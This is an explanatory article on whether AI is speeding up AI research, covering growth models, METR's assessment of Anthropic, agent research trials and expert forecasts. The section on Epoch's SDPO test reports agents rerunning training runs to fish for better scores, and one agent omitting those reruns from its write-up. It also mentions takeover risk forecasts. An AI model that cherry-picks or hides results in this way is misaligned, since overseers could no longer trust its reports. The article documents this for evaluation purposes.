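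Each doubling of capability then requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, because ideas get harder to find. But the researchers are also twice as capable, so they work twice as fast. Dividing one by the other gives the time for each doubling, compared with the last:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling is quicker than the last if r is more than 1, and slower if r is less than 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

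| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 21 months | 29 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 30 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 59 months | 27 years |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient, and ten make it about a thousand times as efficient. A modest difference in r therefore determines whether a thousandfold gain takes two and a half years or a generation. At r = 1.4 the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 33 months, which is impossible, so r would have to fall as the software approached its limits.

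Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho compared past research effort with gains in several kinds of software, and put r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide uncertainty. In 2025 Davidson and a colleague at Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a median of 1.2. If r is 0.4, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, while if r is 3.6, it takes about 40% less time.

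It is hard to do much better with historical data, because the number of researchers and their computing power grew together. If vision software became much more efficient while laboratories hired more people and bought many more chips, the record doesn't show how much the extra people would have achieved with the old chips. An automated laboratory might soon have a million new researchers and only its existing chips.

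### Why experiments may hold it back

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines two obstacles to an intelligence explosion. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models could take months.

The growth model can include a shortage of chips by assuming that their number is fixed and that research effort depends equally on labour and computing power, so that multiplying either one by four only doubles research effort. A doubling of AI's capability then raises the pace of research by only 41%, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. At r = 1.4, the doublings no longer speed up. Each takes 16% longer than the one before, and five take 41 months instead of 21. The loop would accelerate only if r were above 2.

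Forethought thinks there are plausible ways round this. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If doubling software efficiency also doubled the number of useful experiments, the shortage would disappear from the formula and the loop would again accelerate at any r above 1. This works best if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. But some methods, such as Davidson's example of mixture-of-experts models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Researchers may have to test those at close to full size, and full-size runs need more compute with every generation.

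Training time seems less of a problem early on. With r = 1.4, the fifth doubling would take 2.7 months, so three-month training runs would only just have begun to delay progress. Companies could also use better algorithms to shorten their runs instead of building larger models. A minimum training time would still rule out the fastest version of an explosion, in which capability doubles every few days.

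### What METR found inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from a METR study of Anthropic. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

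METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the best estimate was a speed-up of 1.9 times. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. "Twice as fast" here means twice as many ECI points a year, which may not be twice as much useful progress.

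Part of the result comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's public models alone would also be consistent with a sudden improvement in one model, Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The internal models are not consistent with that explanation. Mowshowitz also notes that Greenblatt, whose forecasts had been fairly careful, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

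METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though it thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. The public can't check the reasoning behind the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Without that evidence, outsiders can't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation that much of the speed-up came from Anthropic adopting large-scale RL later than OpenAI did. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

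Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much AI must be helping individual researchers to produce such a result. Capability grows through both better algorithms and more computing power. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and the contribution of computing power has not changed, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour must rise by the square of three, or ninefold. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is about tenfold, which she compares to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

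The guess depends heavily on the equal weights. If labour had a weight of 70% instead of 50%, a threefold improvement would need only about five times as much labour, and with a weight of 30%, almost forty times as much. Anthropic's staff told the company that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, but this is weak support for the guess because people judge their own productivity badly. The programmers in METR's trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, because it had a small sample, coarse questions and unhelpful framing. Anthropic's summary of that survey had counted one missing answer as a no.

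If Cotra is roughly right, both sides can use her result. Labour has increased tenfold within about a year, which is extraordinary, but the pace of progress has only doubled. Returns to extra labour are therefore already diminishing steeply, as one would expect if experiments are the scarcer resource.

Anthropic has reasons both to play up and to play down how much AI speeds up its research, because investors may like the idea of a product that improves itself, while regulators may want to restrict it. Its safety policy sets a threshold for the pace of progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. In its review of the company's August risk report, METR (2026) also judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed an early-warning threshold. On 10 November,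 Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR took no payment for the assessment, but it depended on Anthropic for the data and for permission to publish them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published more figures than Anthropic but let outsiders examine less. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company also cautioned that overall progress probably would not keep up with its measures of activity, such as lines of code and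 numbers of experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

A second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on 18 November. It estimated that, of the research tasks given to agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, highlights how uneven the results were. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users.

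This unevenness is a problem for Patel's argument. Developers can check inference code fairly easily, by measuring its speed and comparing its output with the old code's. Yet agents did much worse at writing it than at monitoring training runs, which requires more judgement about what looks wrong. A checkable answer lets developers train a model on a task, but it doesn't guarantee the model will soon be good at it.

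Tasks that AI can't do can also limit how much it speeds up research. If they take up 10% of a researcher's time, the researcher can never become more than ten times as productive, even if AI does everything else instantly. Raising AI's average success rate doesn't lift that limit unless AI can do some of the remaining work.

The rate of 46% may also reflect how people use the agents. Researchers decide which tasks to hand over, and as they learn what the agents do well, the success rate can rise without any improvement in the models. It can also fall if they give a better model harder tasks. Spending is a cruder sign of usefulness but harder to fake. According to Patel, agent use by the heaviest tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers rose from about $1,000 a day in early summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. These figures are based on internal prices, however, and a company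 trying to automate research has reasons to encourage its staff to use agents.

Google DeepMind reported the opposite result in October. It found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index rose at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and more investment in the organisation.

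On 29 November The News International reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. This and the October finding could both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, Google may need AI's help just to keep its old pace, and the help would be important without making the trend steeper. Kavukcuoglu was also using the term broadly, to mean AI helping to build its successors. The October finding is better evidence about speed because it came with a measurement, though Google made the measurement itself and outsiders can't inspect the index.

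### Can agents do original research?

Agents do well when a research task comes with a score. Prime Intellect, a company that develops open AI models, tested 18 models on a contest to train a small language model more efficiently. It ran 153 attempts, some lasting eight days, and agents beat the human baseline. But Prime Intellect was not strongly convinced that these methods would work on a large model.

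*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI. Epoch chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO gives the model more detailed feedback than a single score for a whole attempt, which addresses a weakness of RL that Sutskever complained about. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

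On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch accounted for the slowdown. Even that improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up. Results in machine learning vary by chance. If this variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will on average score almost two points above the method's true level, so a useless method can look like an improvement.

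That behaviour weakens the comparison with mathematics. The Lean checker rejects every false step in a proof and is easy to rerun. Machine learning experiments take hours or weeks, and their results are noisy and can mislead anyone who chooses which runs to report. An automated laboratory of such agents would need people, or other very reliable agents, to check each claim before the next project relied on it.

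The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting the source, but it still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments, although the method does work. It lacked the stubbornness that Sutskever values in a researcher. It knew about the method but treated its own failed experiments as proof against it.

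Epoch's comparison is demanding because SDPO succeeded, and most people who try to improve a training method don't succeed. The test also covered only one invention, so the models might have done better with another. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research that has no score to improve. It gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission. The study used this method because ordinary peer review is inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers,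 one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those of the human researchers, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They repeatedly sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that people later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

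These failures look like a research example of the unreliable generalisation Sutskever describes. The agents could do each technical step but misjudged when a question was settled, when to start again and how much time they had left. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software reproduced nearly all of the failures, so poor agent software was probably not the main cause.

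The study covered only two projects. Its graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, were already known for arguing that AI will change society slowly, though they published much of the material so that others could judge it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after the experiment, and nobody has published the same test with either. AI is improving so quickly in 2026 that results from July are already a weak guide to what a company's best internal model can do.

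### Naam's and Erdil's objections

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and will keep advancing incredibly fast, but he denies that this feedback loop will run away. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If his measure of strength works like r, that puts r between 0.1 and 0.2. Even at 0.2, each doubling would take 16 times as long as the last, so a six-month doubling would be followed by one that took eight years. Almost all further progress would then have to come from more chips and more people.

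Naam argues that companies have kept up their pace only by spending exponentially more, and that they may now need better AI just to maintain it. He also thinks real research is much harder than the tests suggest. In September he wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, six weeks later, is the best evidence against that claim, and Patel relies on it to argue that AI is already speeding up its own development. But a doubled pace is far short of runaway acceleration, and if the doubling took ten times the labour, as Cotra estimates, Naam's point about diminishing returns still holds. He concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

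Patel agrees with much of this. When a reader said they saw no such progress in their own job, he replied that AI is currently worse than people at almost everything, and that well-defined coding is a small part of information technology, which is itself about 1% of the economy. His argument requires AI to excel at only one narrow thing, AI research. Evidence that agents fail at research therefore counts against his argument, but their failures at architecture or video editing don't.

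Erdil doubts how much automated research could achieve by itself. He co-founded Mechanize, which builds RL environments, so he has a commercial interest in AI that needs a lot of training on particular jobs. In an interview with Patel in April 2025, he and Besiroglu argued that new algorithms have tended to come with more computing power, because researchers needed larger experiments to find and test them. A million automated researchers sharing today's chips would therefore achieve much less than one might expect from their number. The two also thought "intelligence explosion" was as misleading as calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". The Industrial Revolution depended on changes in trade, transport, finance and law as well as steam power, and they thought AI would need similar changes.

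The part of this objection about computing power is the same as the compute shortage in the growth model, so Forethought's answer applies to it. Anthropic's experience weakly supports Erdil's view, since a large rise in labour seems to have produced a much smaller rise in progress. The part about the wider economy is harder to answer from inside a laboratory. Much of what an expert knows, such as how a particular hospital handles emergencies, is in no dataset, and a company can't learn it by running experiments on its own chips.

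Patel replies to such critics that breakthroughs in learning spread. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and it also worked for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and these became useful in many other fields. If automated researchers found a method that let a model learn a job by doing it, the model could learn the hospital's habits by working there. The missing data Erdil describes would then delay it by months of work experience rather than decades. But both of Patel's examples spread to fields where developers already had plenty of data or could check the answers. Neither example shows that a method tuned on games and loss figures would learn well from a few months of confusing, unscored experience, which is the ability Sutskever thinks is missing.

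Epoch plans to expand its test and repeat it on newer models. A better result would be stronger evidence that AI can automate AI research than further growth in code or spending. It would be especially strong if an agent invented a training method it could not have read about and reported the result honestly, and a company then used the method in its largest model.

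## What experts and forecasters now expect

METR's assessment of Anthropic led several forecasters to bring their dates forward, in some cases to 2027. The largest recent panel of outside experts still gives a median of 2050. Part of this gap is real disagreement, but much of it comes from people forecasting different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things people may mean by "timelines", from the first system with some particular ability to the death of every human.

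### The latest forecasts

On 25 November 2026, Digg reported a forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. His "Minimal AGI" can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports the October forecast of Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis. His standard is human-level ability across a broad range of cognition. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, gave his forecast to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*. Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo gave theirs to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

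Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose newest dates are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group uses two milestones. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to superintelligence.

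| Forecaster | Milestone | Date and probability | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman | Late 2030 to late 2045, no probability | Runs SSI, which depends on the need for a new method |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Before 2028, over 50% and provisionally 65% | Co-founder of Google DeepMind |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029, no probability | Co-founder of Google DeepMind |
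| Christiano, November 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything | Within a year, about 1 in 3 if companies do not slow down | Heads a safety research centre and recently joined OpenAI's board |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takes over or disempowers humanity | Within a year, nearer 10% than 1% | As above |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, no probability | Podcaster who has invested in Mechanize |
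| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Campaigns for a slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | Before 2028, 35% to 65% depending on the author | As above |
| Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | Before 2029, about 20% | Works at Google DeepMind and co-founded Mechanize |
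| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | As above |

Legg's and Erdil's forecasts are closer than their dates suggest, because an AI could match a typical person in 2027 and still fall well short of automating every job in 2039. Kokotajlo and Erdil do disagree about the same event, the intelligence explosion, which Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance and Erdil about 20%. (Erdil's stated range was 10% to 20% over the next three years, a slightly longer period.) They agreed that this difference matters less than it seems, because governments would need a plan even if the chance were 20%.

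Several of these numbers also depend on what companies do. Christiano assumes that nobody slows down when he gives a chance of 1 in 3, but his takeover risk of around 10% allows for the possibility that somebody will. He thinks the risk would be significantly higher if developers moved at full speed. Because the two figures rest on different assumptions, dividing one by the other, which gives about 30%, does not produce his estimate of the chance that a superintelligence would take over.

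Forecasting an early date helps a large AI company raise money, but it also helps campaigners who want that company to stop. Sutskever's range suits SSI, which needs superintelligence to arrive late enough for its rivals' methods to fail but soon enough for its investors to wait. These interests don't make a forecast wrong, and people at the same company can still differ widely, as Legg and Erdil do.

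### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Project publishes its reasoning in more detail than anyone else in the table. Its simulation, the AI Futures Model, starts with an easier milestone, the automated coder. A company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder requires, then simulates how quickly effective compute will grow, including how much AI speeds up its own development. Later milestones depend heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

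The original version used METR's time horizons to estimate what an automated coder requires. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo assumed in April that such a coder needs an 80% horizon of one year. The best 80% horizon at the time was about 1.5 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon would have to double 10.4 times. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that would take until late 2029.

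But the doublings can speed up in the model. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the total falls from 42 months to 27 and the date moves to mid-2028, which was Kokotajlo's median. This one assumption about the shape of the curve moves the date by more than a year. In its August update, the AI Futures Project identified a worse problem: nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

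The group therefore added a method based on coding uplift, U, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company. It assumes that U − 1, the part of their speed that AI adds, doubles every d months:

months until the automated coder = d × log2[(U_goal − 1) ÷ (U_now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder and a doubling time of five months. Those estimates imply 4.25 doublings, which would take 21 months and end in May 2028. If the uplift in August was only 1.2, the higher of the two rough figures from METR's second trial, the same calculation gives 33 months and a date of May 2029.

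The doubling time is the weakest of the three inputs. It comes from surveys in which Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 1.25 and then, seven months later, at 4. The group points out that employees who always exaggerate by the same amount would not distort the growth rate much. But the first figure is the median answer from 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so the two may not be comparable. At face value, the answers imply a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo used five, partly in deference to colleagues who expected slower growth.

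A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may still have leaned towards their existing views.

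### Why its dates moved later and then earlier

The group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which an intelligence explosion takes place in 2027. Many readers took it as a prediction for that year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true if, for example, 2027 has a 15% chance of being the year AGI arrives and no other year has more than 12%. In that case 2027 is the most likely year, but AGI will probably not arrive in it.

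In December 2025 the group replaced its old model with the AI Futures Model, and the medians moved later. Eli Lifland had expected a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, in 2030. His new median for the automated coder was early 2032, and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. The medians moved mainly because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less while people still did part of the coding.

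The dates moved earlier again in April 2026, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. New models had continued the fast growth in horizons that began in 2024, and the two men cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone makes his date about six months earlier. In August the dates hardly moved, and the group judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*.

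Three months later, METR's assessment surprised the group. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The group had moved its dates later in December 2025 because it expected little speed-up from partial automation. That expectation now looks like a large part of the error, though the group has not settled on an explanation.

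For their new forecast, they kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up from AI matched METR's estimate. In half of those, a superhuman AI researcher exists by February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later, because it implied that the speed-up had grown more slowly since then than in most of the futures they had kept. Simpler extrapolations, which mostly ignore further acceleration, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

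Filtering a simulation in this way is reasonable, but when almost none of the simulated futures match the facts, the few that remain come from unusual combinations of inputs. A model that assigned only a 4% chance to what actually happened may also have the wrong structure. The measurement is uncertain too, as METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3. If the total is 1.3 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.24.

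Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's finding but denies that it is evidence about the final step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field. The new forecasts assume that this step will be quick. Giving a 70% chance to the superhuman researcher in 2027 and 50% to the broader AI implies that, if the first arrives that year, the second has about a 71% chance of following by the end of it. People who expect superintelligence later usually doubt that the step will be so quick, because AI would need data from fields outside AI research. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's faster progress came partly from having more computing power for experiments.

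Mowshowitz takes a position in between. He thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than merely possible. He would still be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

### What surveys of experts report

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 with 339 experts and repeatedly asks them for forecasts. LEAP also surveys members of the public and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a world-events forecasting tournament funded by the American intelligence services.

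The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's latest forecasts of AGI, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey set a very high bar, requiring a commercially available system to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of economically valuable tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

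Reports of the survey often leave out the assumption that AGI arrives this century. Without it, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers. By 2045, the end of Sutskever's range, the chance is about 30%. That doesn't directly contradict him, because his learner could exist for years before it mastered every profession at an acceptable price.

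In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, surveyed 475 people about methods rather than dates. About two thirds of them worked at universities. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Sutskever made a similar claim months later, when most of the field apparently already agreed with it. But the respondents had seen only the first reasoning models, and some may have taken "current approaches" to mean pretraining alone.

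Anthropic polled its staff and American adults in August 2026 for *The AI expectations gap*, published that October. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how fast it would improve. Anthropic's employees see unreleased models, which should help them judge this, but they also chose to work there, and many stand to gain financially if they are right.

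### How wording changes the answer

The clearest example of a wording effect comes from the AI Impacts survey of late 2023, which Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and several colleagues later published. The 2,778 respondents had all published at the leading AI conferences. The survey asked some of them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. It asked others when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2116.

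An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The forecast date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but it was 69 years later, as Sarma and colleagues noted. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to face the contradiction. One likely reason for the gap is that "task" suggests something short and well defined, such as translating a page, while "occupation" suggests a surgeon's or teacher's whole working life of unexpected situations. Similarly, in tests of real work, models do far better on neatly specified tasks than on whole freelance projects.

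Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others for its chance of happening by a given year. The second question tends to produce later dates, perhaps because people asked about the next ten years feel that a small number is the safe answer.

LEAP misdescribed the answers to one of its early questions, about whether AI progress would be slow, moderate or rapid by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that LEAP had asked what percentage of its panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030, but had reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and that everyone will recognise it if it happens. The share choosing "rapid" will then be either 100% or 0%, and 0% is more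 likely, so the expert's best single guess is 0% rather than 30%. LEAP corrected its description but said its main findings held.

LEAP uses such questions because someone must eventually decide whether the forecast came true, and a later vote of the panel can settle that. Its AGI question works the same way, so the forecast is strictly for when more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. A cautious panel might take several years to agree, so the forecast dates could be later than the arrival of AGI itself.

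### Who answers, and when

Of the 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and the other 157 were economists and research staff at policy think tanks. Economists may well be better than programmers at judging how quickly firms will replace accountants, but they have no special insight into whether a new training method will work. Superforecasters have shown skill at predicting elections and wars over a year or so, where past cases provide a guide. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that they expected recent AI progress to be slower than it was.

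A large sample also helps less than one might expect, because forecasters read the same reports and each other's posts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a group of public forecasters who moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Everyone in the group who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it the same way. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the average of n forecasts is about as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

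n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between experts' forecasts were 0.5, a panel of 339 would be equivalent to about two independent people. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce it to about ten. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but the forecasts have moved together, which suggests that it is substantial. Many of the forecasters' revisions since November also rely on the same METR assessment, which gives them another common influence.

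The most serious limitation of these forecasts is now their age. LEAP's AGI question closed on 11 May 2026, before any model had done well on ARC-AGI-3 and before the results on the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. In the same survey, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. LEAP's experts had also given AI only a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027.

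Past behaviour suggests that LEAP's panellists would not revise their dates sharply if asked again now. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP twice asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate, on a ten-point scale, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The average expert's rating rose by 0.2 points and the average superforecaster's by 0.4. Almost three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. The next few years will show whether they were right to change so little or were slow to learn.

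### How many agree with Sutskever's diagnosis

Many people share Sutskever's conclusion for different reasons. In the AAAI survey, more than 60% of respondents thought that a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, working largely with explicit rules and logic, whereas Sutskever is looking for a better way for neural networks to learn. LEAP's forecasters divided along similar lines over the Millennium Prize problems. Those who gave low probabilities often argued that language models could not produce the necessary ideas and that AI needed entirely new architectures. Those who gave high probabilities mostly thought that better language models, with tools such as Lean, would be enough, and they were right about mathematics.

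LeCun blames the lack of a "world model" that connects causes with effects. In January he complained that "the AI industry is completely LLM-pilled" and that everyone in Silicon Valley is working on the same approach (Fortune, 2026). His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, gives him much the same kind of stake in this debate as Sutskever has.

Others also worry about reliability. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats reliable work over long periods as a requirement for the widespread automation of mental work. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project suggested in August that "epistemics and alignment" could become the main obstacle even to automated coding. A model might then have the technical skill for a job but misjudge the evidence or fail to do what its user wanted. This resembles Sutskever's complaint about erratic failures. Even so, by November Halstead, like his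 co-authors, expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Among the forecasters with early dates, Patel still holds that models lack basic learning abilities. Kokotajlo accepts that they need too much data, but expects this and other limitations to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has taken over AI research. Erdil doubts that automated researchers could get that far with a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. These three disagree more about whether people must supply the missing abilities before AI can improve itself than about what today's models lack. Sutskever thinks someone has to find the better way of learning first, which may help explain why his range of dates begins about where Patel's ends.

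## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Forecasters disagree by decades, and it may take years to find out who is right. Checking their earlier forecasts is a quicker, though indirect, test. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three years earlier, superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

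The Brier score is (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The superforecasters score (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the experts 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The rule also gives people a reason to state the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 for saying 30%, but 0.30 for saying zero.

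One bad score proves little, because an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 cases. A fair judgement requires many forecasts with probabilities. The most famous forecasts about AI include no probabilities, so we can only check whether the predicted event happened on time.

### Long-range forecasts since the 1950s

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 29 years late. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him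 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but he later disputed the quotation.

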